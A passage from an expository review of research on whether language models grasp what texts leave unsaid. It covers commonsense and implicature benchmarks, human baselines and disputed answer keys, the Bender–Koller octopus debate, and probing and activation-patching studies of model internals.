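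De Santis and colleagues conclude that the models' lists were mostly acceptable but incomplete. However, about 34 students judged each Social IQA list and 12 or 13 workers judged each COPA list, and the table appears to combine the items they all added. A group will think of things that any one reader would miss, so the additions don't show that a model's list was less complete than a typical person's.

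The judges also rated items that the models had discarded. On the Social IQA sentences, Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5% of its candidate items as wrong, while people rejected only 7.0%. On COPA, the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also rejected a much larger share of GPT-4o mini's items on COPA (14.9%) than on Social IQA (1.5%). De Santis and colleagues suggest that COPA's shorter, more factual sentences give less support for guesses about people's feelings and intentions. But students judged one set and paid workers the other, so the difference between the datasets may have come from the judges.

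The models were also cautious about the order of events. They found no clear order in about a third of the pairs, whereas people nearly always found one. In other cases the models were not cautious enough. In one sentence, a sales associate accused a girl of stealing, and a model listed the theft as a fact.

### Missing premises in arguments

Arguments seem to offer a stricter way to check an unstated item. Somebody who says "The forecast predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella" has left out a premise. If $r$ stands for the forecast and $u$ for the advice, then $r$ alone does not prove $u$, but adding "if $r$, then $u$" does:

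$$\{r\} \not\vdash u, \qquad \{r,\; r \rightarrow u\} \vdash u$$

A computer can check such a proof, but it can't tell whether the added premise is the one the speaker had in mind. The same method repairs "The forecast predicts rain, so you should buy a horse." The speaker with the umbrella was presumably assuming that umbrellas keep people dry and that the listener wants to stay dry. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore uses proof only to check that an argument is complete, and relies on known patterns of argument to limit what annotators may add. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part.)

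Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, had the model DeepSeek V3.2 write one, two or three steps leading from a premise to a claim. Other programs translated the sentences into logic and checked whether the claim followed, treating phrases as equivalent if their meanings were close enough. In one item, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the programs accepted a claim that they should have accepted:

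| Added premise | Stories such as Jane's | Short arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The benchmark's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Adding the benchmark's own premise, which is the correct answer, hardly helped, so the programs were poor at recognising a good premise. The generated steps may have done better because of their wording. DeepSeek had access to the claim when it wrote them, and each extra step gave the programs more phrases to match with the claim. The programs did not get worse at rejecting unhelpful steps, but DeepSeek wrote those too, under instructions to make them lead away from the claim. Feng and Hunter did not ask people whether the helpful steps were what the arguer meant.

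A follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), tells the model whether the premise supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, so the model only has to supply a justification.

### Implications that a word signals

"Rosa has stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, as the word "stopped" signals. "Rosa gave away her lighter and ashtrays" suggests the same thing, but only to a reader who knows what smokers own. A model could get every sentence with "stopped" right by applying one rule, without knowing anything about smoking, so its score on those sentences would not predict how well it would interpret the one about the lighter.

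Recent results differ in the same way between kinds of implicature, or suggested meaning. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models on 271 examples, called ImplicatureX. The model had to say whether the suggested statement was true:

| What suggests the unstated part | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
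| The word "some", which suggests "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B, among others) |
| A causal link in a news article | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| A reply in a made-up conversation | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| A remark in a real phone conversation | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The researchers then removed the text and asked the models only whether the suggested statement was true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got all 46 "some" items right. One statement was that not all places tax a certain thing, which is a good guess about almost any tax. A perfect score on these items is therefore no evidence that a model noticed the word "some".

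The low scores on real conversations are also hard to interpret. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course," and the expected inference is that they golf near home, though plenty of people live near a golf course and never play. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B accepted fewer than half of the expected inferences. But "true" was always the right answer, so the test favours models that agree with everything over cautious ones.

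The scoring also favoured people over models. People rated how likely each statement was on a scale from 1 to 7, and an item counted as correct if its ratings were above the raters' own averages. Half of the items each person saw included a later remark that withdrew the suggestion, which lowered those averages. A middling rating could therefore count as correct, whereas a model had to prefer "true" to "false".

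A test can control for word cues by keeping the wording the same and changing the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with questions that suggest different things in different contexts. Models asked to write new contexts and interpretations produced more varied situations than people did, but some of their interpretations went beyond what the context supported.

Word cues and world knowledge can also conflict. In "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit," the word "his" signals that Jack has a wetsuit, but a reader might think he has one only if he dives. In "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit," the condition has nothing to do with wetsuits. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people and four models to rate how likely it was, from 0 to 7, that the person had the item. People gave lower ratings when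 the condition was irrelevant. GPT-5 gave both wetsuit sentences a 6, from which Azin and colleagues infer that it relied on the word cue and ignored relevance.

Without extra context, GPT-5's mean rating rose from 5.83 for relevant conditions to 6.53 for irrelevant ones. The theory described in the paper predicts this increase. If liking coffee has no bearing on whether Sara has a wetsuit, the speaker must be taking it for granted that she has one, and the instructions said to assume that the speaker was reliable. GPT-5's ratings fit the theory but differed from people's ratings, so its score depends on which of the two is used as the standard.

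### When people disagree with the answer key

Most benchmarks of everyday knowledge use people's judgments as the standard, sometimes the judgments of very few people. For Social IQA, five workers voted on each answer. For CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice benchmark, one person approved what another had written.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, rechecked 125 questions from each benchmark. Five people rated the plausibility of each option without seeing the other options. For 22.4% of the questions, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer.

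In one question, Ash retakes a failed test and makes up for the failure, and the reader has to say how Ash feels. "Proud" averaged 4.8 out of 5, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. The averages are not very reliable, because one rater can shift them noticeably. Four of the five raters gave "relieved" a 4 or 5, and without the fifth rater's 2, its average would have been 4.75.

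The researchers inspected the disputed questions and found that many were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit. They also had people and models answer the questions with all the options in view:

| | Disputed questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, people | 71.2% | 94.4% | 89.1% |
| Social IQA, GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, people | 70.4% | 92.6% | 87.4% |
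| CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 84.3% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 was 3.1 points behind people overall but only 0.6 points behind on the undisputed questions. Most of its apparent lack of common sense therefore came from questions whose official answers are disputed. Still, people chose the official answer to about 70% of the disputed questions, so many of those answers are defensible.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, did without an answer key. They showed 4,407 statements to 2,046 people, with about 23 people judging each statement. Each person said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers scored people and 35 models by combining how often their opinion matched the majority's (consensus) with how often they predicted the majority's opinion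 correctly (awareness):

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

People's scores varied a lot, so Nguyen and colleagues compare each model with the whole range of human scores instead of a single "human performance" figure. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person.

A model can score low without lacking knowledge. Of 21 people who judged the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. A model that disagrees loses credit for holding the same opinion as the other nine. People agreed with each other much more often about literal statements than about figures of speech, so an answer key is probably more reliable for what happens to soup on a hot stove than for how someone feels.

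### What goes into a human score

A benchmark's human score depends on who took part. CORE-100's trained raters, for example, chose the required action far more often on its questions than the public did on the car wash question. The score also depends on whether careless participants are excluded. De Santis and colleagues dropped anyone who accepted any of five obviously false items, which removed 26 of 101 paid workers but only one of 206 students. This probably made the remaining workers stricter on average, since the check removes people who accept everything.

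How people compare with models also depends on the test conditions. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated an earlier study in which people had done better than models on short, confusing statements. People did as well as before only when they could look back at the text while answering. In a more natural version of the task, they scored in the middle of the models' range. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), adds that people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions where a reader might reasonably infer more than the text states.

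Researchers can also raise the human score by combining several people's answers. If each person has an 80% chance of giving the official answer, independently of the others, a majority of five gives it 94% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

A model that scores 88% would then be better than a typical person and worse than the "human" score.

An agreement threshold like CORE-100's has a similar effect. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if at least four of five raters give the official answer, and each rater has a 70% chance of doing so. About 53% of such questions will pass. On those questions, the same five raters will have given the official answer 86% of the time, but new raters would give it only 70% of the time. A fair human score should therefore come from people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions.

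Removing disputed questions raises both human and model scores. In Palta and colleagues' Social IQA sample, people's score would rise from 89.1% to 94.4% and GPT-4's from 81.7% to 89.9%. The remaining questions better test knowledge that people share, but they exclude cases like Ash's, where a good reader might answer that pride and relief are about equally likely.

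## Can correct answers show understanding at all?

Suppose a model correctly answered every question anyone could think of about Rosa's story. Some researchers would say it understood the story. Others would want to know how it got the answers. A few would say that a program trained only on text can't understand the story.

### The octopus on the sea floor

The computational linguists Bender and Koller defend the last view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that a system that learns only from form (the words themselves) cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey about the world.

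Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is about an octopus. Two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the messages for as long as it likes. Then it cuts one person off and replies in their place. The other person writes that she has built a coconut catapult and asks for comments. Later, she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no experience of coconuts, bears or sticks, so Bender and Koller expect it to give vague replies that eventually give it away.

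The octopus is brilliant, but if the messages never connect the word "bear" to a bear, it cannot work out the connection. The argument therefore does not depend on language models being too simple. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a rule-following machine would not think even if it behaved exactly like a person. Bender and Koller make a different claim, that a system that learns only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

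They also gave some bear and arithmetic problems to GPT-2, which did badly, and suggested that simple arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM". That was wrong, since GPT-3 got the arithmetic right when the writer Gwern Branwen gave it similar prompts. After some careful prompting, it also gave reasonable advice about bears. But passing any particular test can't refute the main argument, which claims only that there is some test such a system would fail. GPT-2's mistakes did little to support that claim.

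### How much of the world is in the text?

Julian Michael's blog post *To Dissect an Octopus* collects replies from the debate that followed. The computer scientist Graham Neubig suggested that a system could learn most of the structure of meaning from text, then connect it to the world with only a little direct contact. In Michael's example, the octopus has worked out which colour words name lighter, warmer or more saturated colours than others, without knowing what those qualities look like. Once it comes ashore and somebody shows it examples of those few qualities, it can pick out lavender without having been shown that colour. Michael concludes that it learned the word partly under water and partly on land.

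Bender accepted in the discussion that a "toe hold" in the world, combined with the patterns in language, could take a learner a long way. The dispute is then about how large that toehold must be and whether text itself can provide it.

Computer code suggests that correct answers can sometimes show understanding. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on Java programs alone could never work out what a program outputs, because it has seen only the code. But programmers write tests into their code that specify what a function should return. To predict the next word of such a test, a model has to predict the result. Bender and Koller replied that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise these tests, which would already be partial grounding. Michael doubts that the developer would have to do this, since the tests have a regular form that a good learner might learn to recognise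 without help.

Causes are harder for the octopus to learn because it can only listen. If smoke and pizza often occur in the same messages, it can't burn some soup to find out which leads to which. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives one reason why text might still teach a model about causes. Scientific writing often reports what happened when somebody changed something, and its patterns follow real causes because the writers understood them. This explains how a model could learn causes from text, but it doesn't show whether a given model has learned the right ones.

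Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. If meaning includes a link to the world, a system without that link lacks meaning even if it answers the question about the pizza correctly. Many of the critics instead follow Alan Turing, who called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a test of behaviour. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, treats understanding as a range of capabilities that a system can have to different degrees. On his definition, correct answers show understanding of whatever the questions cover.

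Many current models also train on images, so the premise that models learn only from form no longer applies to them. But training on images doesn't show whether they infer what a text leaves unsaid, such as that the soup burned.

### Marcus and Davis on reading

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, also judged machines by what they could do. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, they discuss a children's story in which a boy asks a man whether he has lost his wallet, and the man slaps his pocket. A reader knows why the man does this and that he hadn't already noticed the loss, though the text states neither. Marcus and Davis argued that a system that cannot make such inferences is not really reading, even if it can find stated answers in a passage.

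Writers leave so much out that such a system would miss much of what a text conveys. This argument also depends on a definition, since it counts grasping implicit content as part of "reading". But unlike Bender and Koller's claim, it allows success to count as evidence of understanding. Today's best models answer nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try, so the argument, which was strong against the systems of 2019, is much weaker now.

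How strongly a system's success on a test suggests understanding is still a matter of judgment. At a 2015 symposium, somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, another of the challenge's creators, what it would mean if a statistical system solved the Winograd schemas. According to Michael, she replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She was largely right about the schemas. But Michael warns that anyone who gives this answer every time a system passes a test holds a view that no evidence could change.

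### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A system could pass many tests by remembering answers to similar questions. The usual objection to calling this understanding is that the system would fail on a new question, which is a prediction about behaviour. Knowing how a model reaches its answers would help test that prediction, so it matters even to someone who defines understanding entirely by what a system can do.

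Sugawara and colleagues therefore consider the "substantive" aspect of construct validity the most important one for reading tests. This aspect concerns the process behind an answer. They require questions to test the steps they are meant to test, but they don't require a model to go through the same steps as a person.

They argue that looking inside the model is not enough, because even researchers who knew exactly how it worked would still not know what a set of questions measures. They recommend changing the test, which could exclude questions that models can answer with shortcuts, ask for the reasoning that leads to an answer, or include questions about the intermediate steps. Before saying where the princess wandered after escaping, for example, a model should be able to say who escaped and from where.

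*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses 192 passages in which one character moves an object and another may not know it was moved. It tests whether models can identify what the characters believe, and whether they can complete sentences about where the object really is and who put it there. A model that gets the belief right but the location wrong probably isn't keeping track of the story.

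Excluding shortcuts also requires defining them, which is difficult. Sugawara and colleagues point out that the same kind of pattern can count as a bias or as knowledge, depending on where it holds. They call it a dataset bias if it holds only in one benchmark, a word association if it holds across a large body of text, and common sense if it holds in everyday life. Smoke in a kitchen often means burned food in all three settings. To test whether a model uses the story, a question therefore has to describe a case where the pattern fails, such as smoke from a toaster fire.

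### Reading a model's internal states and changing them

As a model processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. Researchers can look for an unstated fact in these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier. For Rosa's story, they would collect many stories in which food burns without the text saying so, and many in which it doesn't burn. The probe calculates

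$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b),$$

where $a$ is the model's list of numbers at some word and layer, $w$ and $b$ are weights the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the food burned. If the probe is right about stories it did not train on, the numbers contain information about burning.

A model may not use information that a probe can read from its internal states. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at eight points during the models' training and on four kinds of simple task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 at all eight points. At the first point, the largest model's own preferences among answers scored only 0.524, so the probe could read information that barely affected what the model would say.

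Xun then pushed the models' numbers in the direction the probe had found by replacing $a$ with $a + \lambda \hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is that direction and $\lambda$ is the size of the push. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, this had no more effect than a push in a random direction. The push made answers worse in four combinations and better in one. A model might still use the information in a form that a single push at one layer doesn't change, but these results do show that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds.

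Li and colleagues found a similar gap in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. Their probes could usually detect whether an unstated constraint applied, but the strength of their signal correlated only weakly with how strongly a model preferred the right answer (0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B).

Causal intervention means changing a model's internal states and observing how its answer changes. One form, activation patching, copies numbers from one run of the model into another. Suppose researchers copy them from a run on a story in which the soup burned into a run on one in which it didn't. If the model then explains the pizza differently, the copied numbers affect its explanation. They may also carry information other than whether the soup burned, so the two stories should differ as little as possible. Winograd-type sentences suit this method because they already come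 in closely matched pairs.

### Swapping the states behind a pronoun

Yamakoshi and colleagues used patching in 2023 to look for situation models in ALBERT, an open model that fills in hidden words. They prepared 200 pairs of sentences, 38 from the original schemas and 162 from WinoGrande. One pair is "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The first "he" is Paul and the second is George. The experiment went like this:

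1. They hid the pronoun in the first sentence and measured how much more probable the model found "Paul" than "George" in its place.
2. They ran the second sentence and saved the model's numbers for every word at every layer.
3. They ran the first sentence again, but replaced the numbers for one word at one layer with those from the second sentence.
4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from "Paul" towards "George".

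The size of the effect is an odds ratio:

$$E = \frac{p(\text{Paul}) / p(\text{George}) \text{ before the swap}}{p(\text{Paul}) / p(\text{George}) \text{ after the swap}}$$

If "Paul" is four times as probable under the model before the swap and half as probable after it, $E$ is 8. If the swap makes no difference, $E$ is 1.

They ran the same procedure on three variations. The first hid the final word, so only grammar identified the pronoun, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't". The second gave both the grammatical clue and the final word. The third compared sentences ending in synonyms, such as "available" and "accessible", where a swap should not change the answer.

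ALBERT got both sentences right in only 63 of the 200 original pairs (31.5%). Changing the final word at least moved its preference in the right direction in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The main analysis covers the 58 pairs that ALBERT got right in both the original and the grammar-only version.

Swapping the numbers for the final word in early layers unsurprisingly changed the answer dramatically, since this is almost the same as changing the word. This effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. By then, swaps elsewhere in the sentence had begun to matter, first at the hidden pronoun (layer 6), then at other words (layer 7) and the two names (layer 9). Information from the final word had evidently spread through the sentence. Swapping synonyms had no significant effect.

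In the grammar-only version, the information moved more directly from the verb to the pronoun. From layer 7 on, swaps at the pronoun had the largest effect. The model seems to handle a grammatical clue differently from one that requires knowing what happens when people make phone calls.

Each layer of ALBERT has 64 attention heads, components that move information between words. Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped the output of each head separately and found that 23 had a significant effect somewhere in the sentence. Some carried information from the final word to neutral places, such as a comma. Others carried it to the two names, and one in the last layer linked the pronoun to one of the names. The order of these steps is uncertain, because the researchers say that the rest of the sentence receives the information before the pronoun does, but the first significant effects they report are in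 the opposite order.

This is good evidence that ALBERT combined the last word with other parts of the sentence before choosing a name. It is less clear whether it had a situation model. It might have learned only that "tried" goes with "successful" and "call" with "available", and combining those words would also spread information through the sentence. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that a model could even prefer "pie" to "boat" before "was tasty" without reading anything else. They tested this simpler explanation by choosing the name whose initial list of numbers was most similar to the final word's. That worked for only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs ALBERT got right. The check rules out the simplest associations but not those that involve several words.

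Swapping one component at a time can also mislead. If two heads do the same job, swapping either one alone may change nothing, so the experiment will miss both. The largest RoBERTa model gave similar results, but the smaller models did not.

### Unstated facts inside newer models

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looks for a fact that the prompt never mentions. It gives Gemma-2-27B puzzles such as "Lausanne, Bern", followed by another city. To continue, the model has to work out that the second item is the capital of the first item's country, which the prompt doesn't name. Other puzzles use the country's calling code instead, as in "Shenzhen, 86".

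The researchers copied the output of a few attention heads from a puzzle about the calling code for Oshawa, a city in Canada, into a puzzle that asks for a capital. The second puzzle needs a different kind of answer, so the copied output can help only if it carries the country rather than the calling code. From such tests, the researchers concluded that a small number of heads work out the unnamed country.

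This is better evidence of an unstated fact than a probe could give, but the model only has to recall which country a city is in. Whether Rosa's soup burned depends on what happened in one kitchen, so a model can't recall it.

Stories about what characters believe come closer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used causal interventions to find out how a model tracks these beliefs. Suppose a story says that Rosa fills a cup with tea while her brother watches, but doesn't say what he thinks is in the cup. According to Prakash and colleagues, a model gives each character and object an internal label based on order of mention, and stores the labels together with the object's state. When the text says that one character can see another, the model adds a label for that relation, which it later uses to look up what the observed character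 did and update the observer's belief. A model that works this way does more than associate "cup" with "tea", because its answer depends on who saw what.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a method that needs no labelled stories. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's current state makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

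$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

which is the average effect of a small change in the numbers at position $t$ on the final layer's numbers at the same or a later position $t'$. They average over a thousand prompts, then use the result to translate the model's state into a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, a method for reading words from its internal states listed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. With other inputs, the listed words showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised what a protein does. Suppressing the part of the internal states that the method reads left the model able to write fluently but made complex internal reasoning harder, so the model evidently uses at least some of that information.

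The lens directly identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. If it listed "burned" as a model read Rosa's story, the model might still be simply associating the word with "smoke". A better test would add the toaster fire to the story and see whether another concept replaced "burned". It would then suppress the concept "burned" inside the model as it read the original story, and see whether the model still explained the pizza correctly.

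### From one kind of sentence to another

*Position* (2026) lists three assumptions behind patching that researchers often leave unstated: that the parts they changed include every route to the answer, that the change did not activate another route, and that the measured behaviour reflects the ability in question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that patching can put a model into a state that no real text would produce, or yield an explanation that holds only for a narrow set of examples.

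A language model may have a mechanism that works for one subject and lack it for another. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a 2021 experiment in which a language model tuned on descriptions of a small world developed internal representations of what each action changed. There was no evidence that these representations explained anything about other kinds of text. The paper calls this a local world model.

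Broader studies tend to give less precise results. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) disabled groups of internal features associated with storytelling. Disabling the features for characters' agency disrupted the order of events more than disabling the features for events did, which suggests the model organises stories largely around who does what. But the features responded partly to surface wording, and the paper calls its interpretation tentative.

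Researchers could test whether the same components matter across different kinds of text by finding those that matter for one kind and then intervening on them while the model processes another. For instance, the heads that link "successful" to Paul might have no effect on whether a model infers that Rosa's soup burned. In that case, the heads would explain how the model resolves some pronouns, but researchers would need a different experiment to explain how it reads the story.
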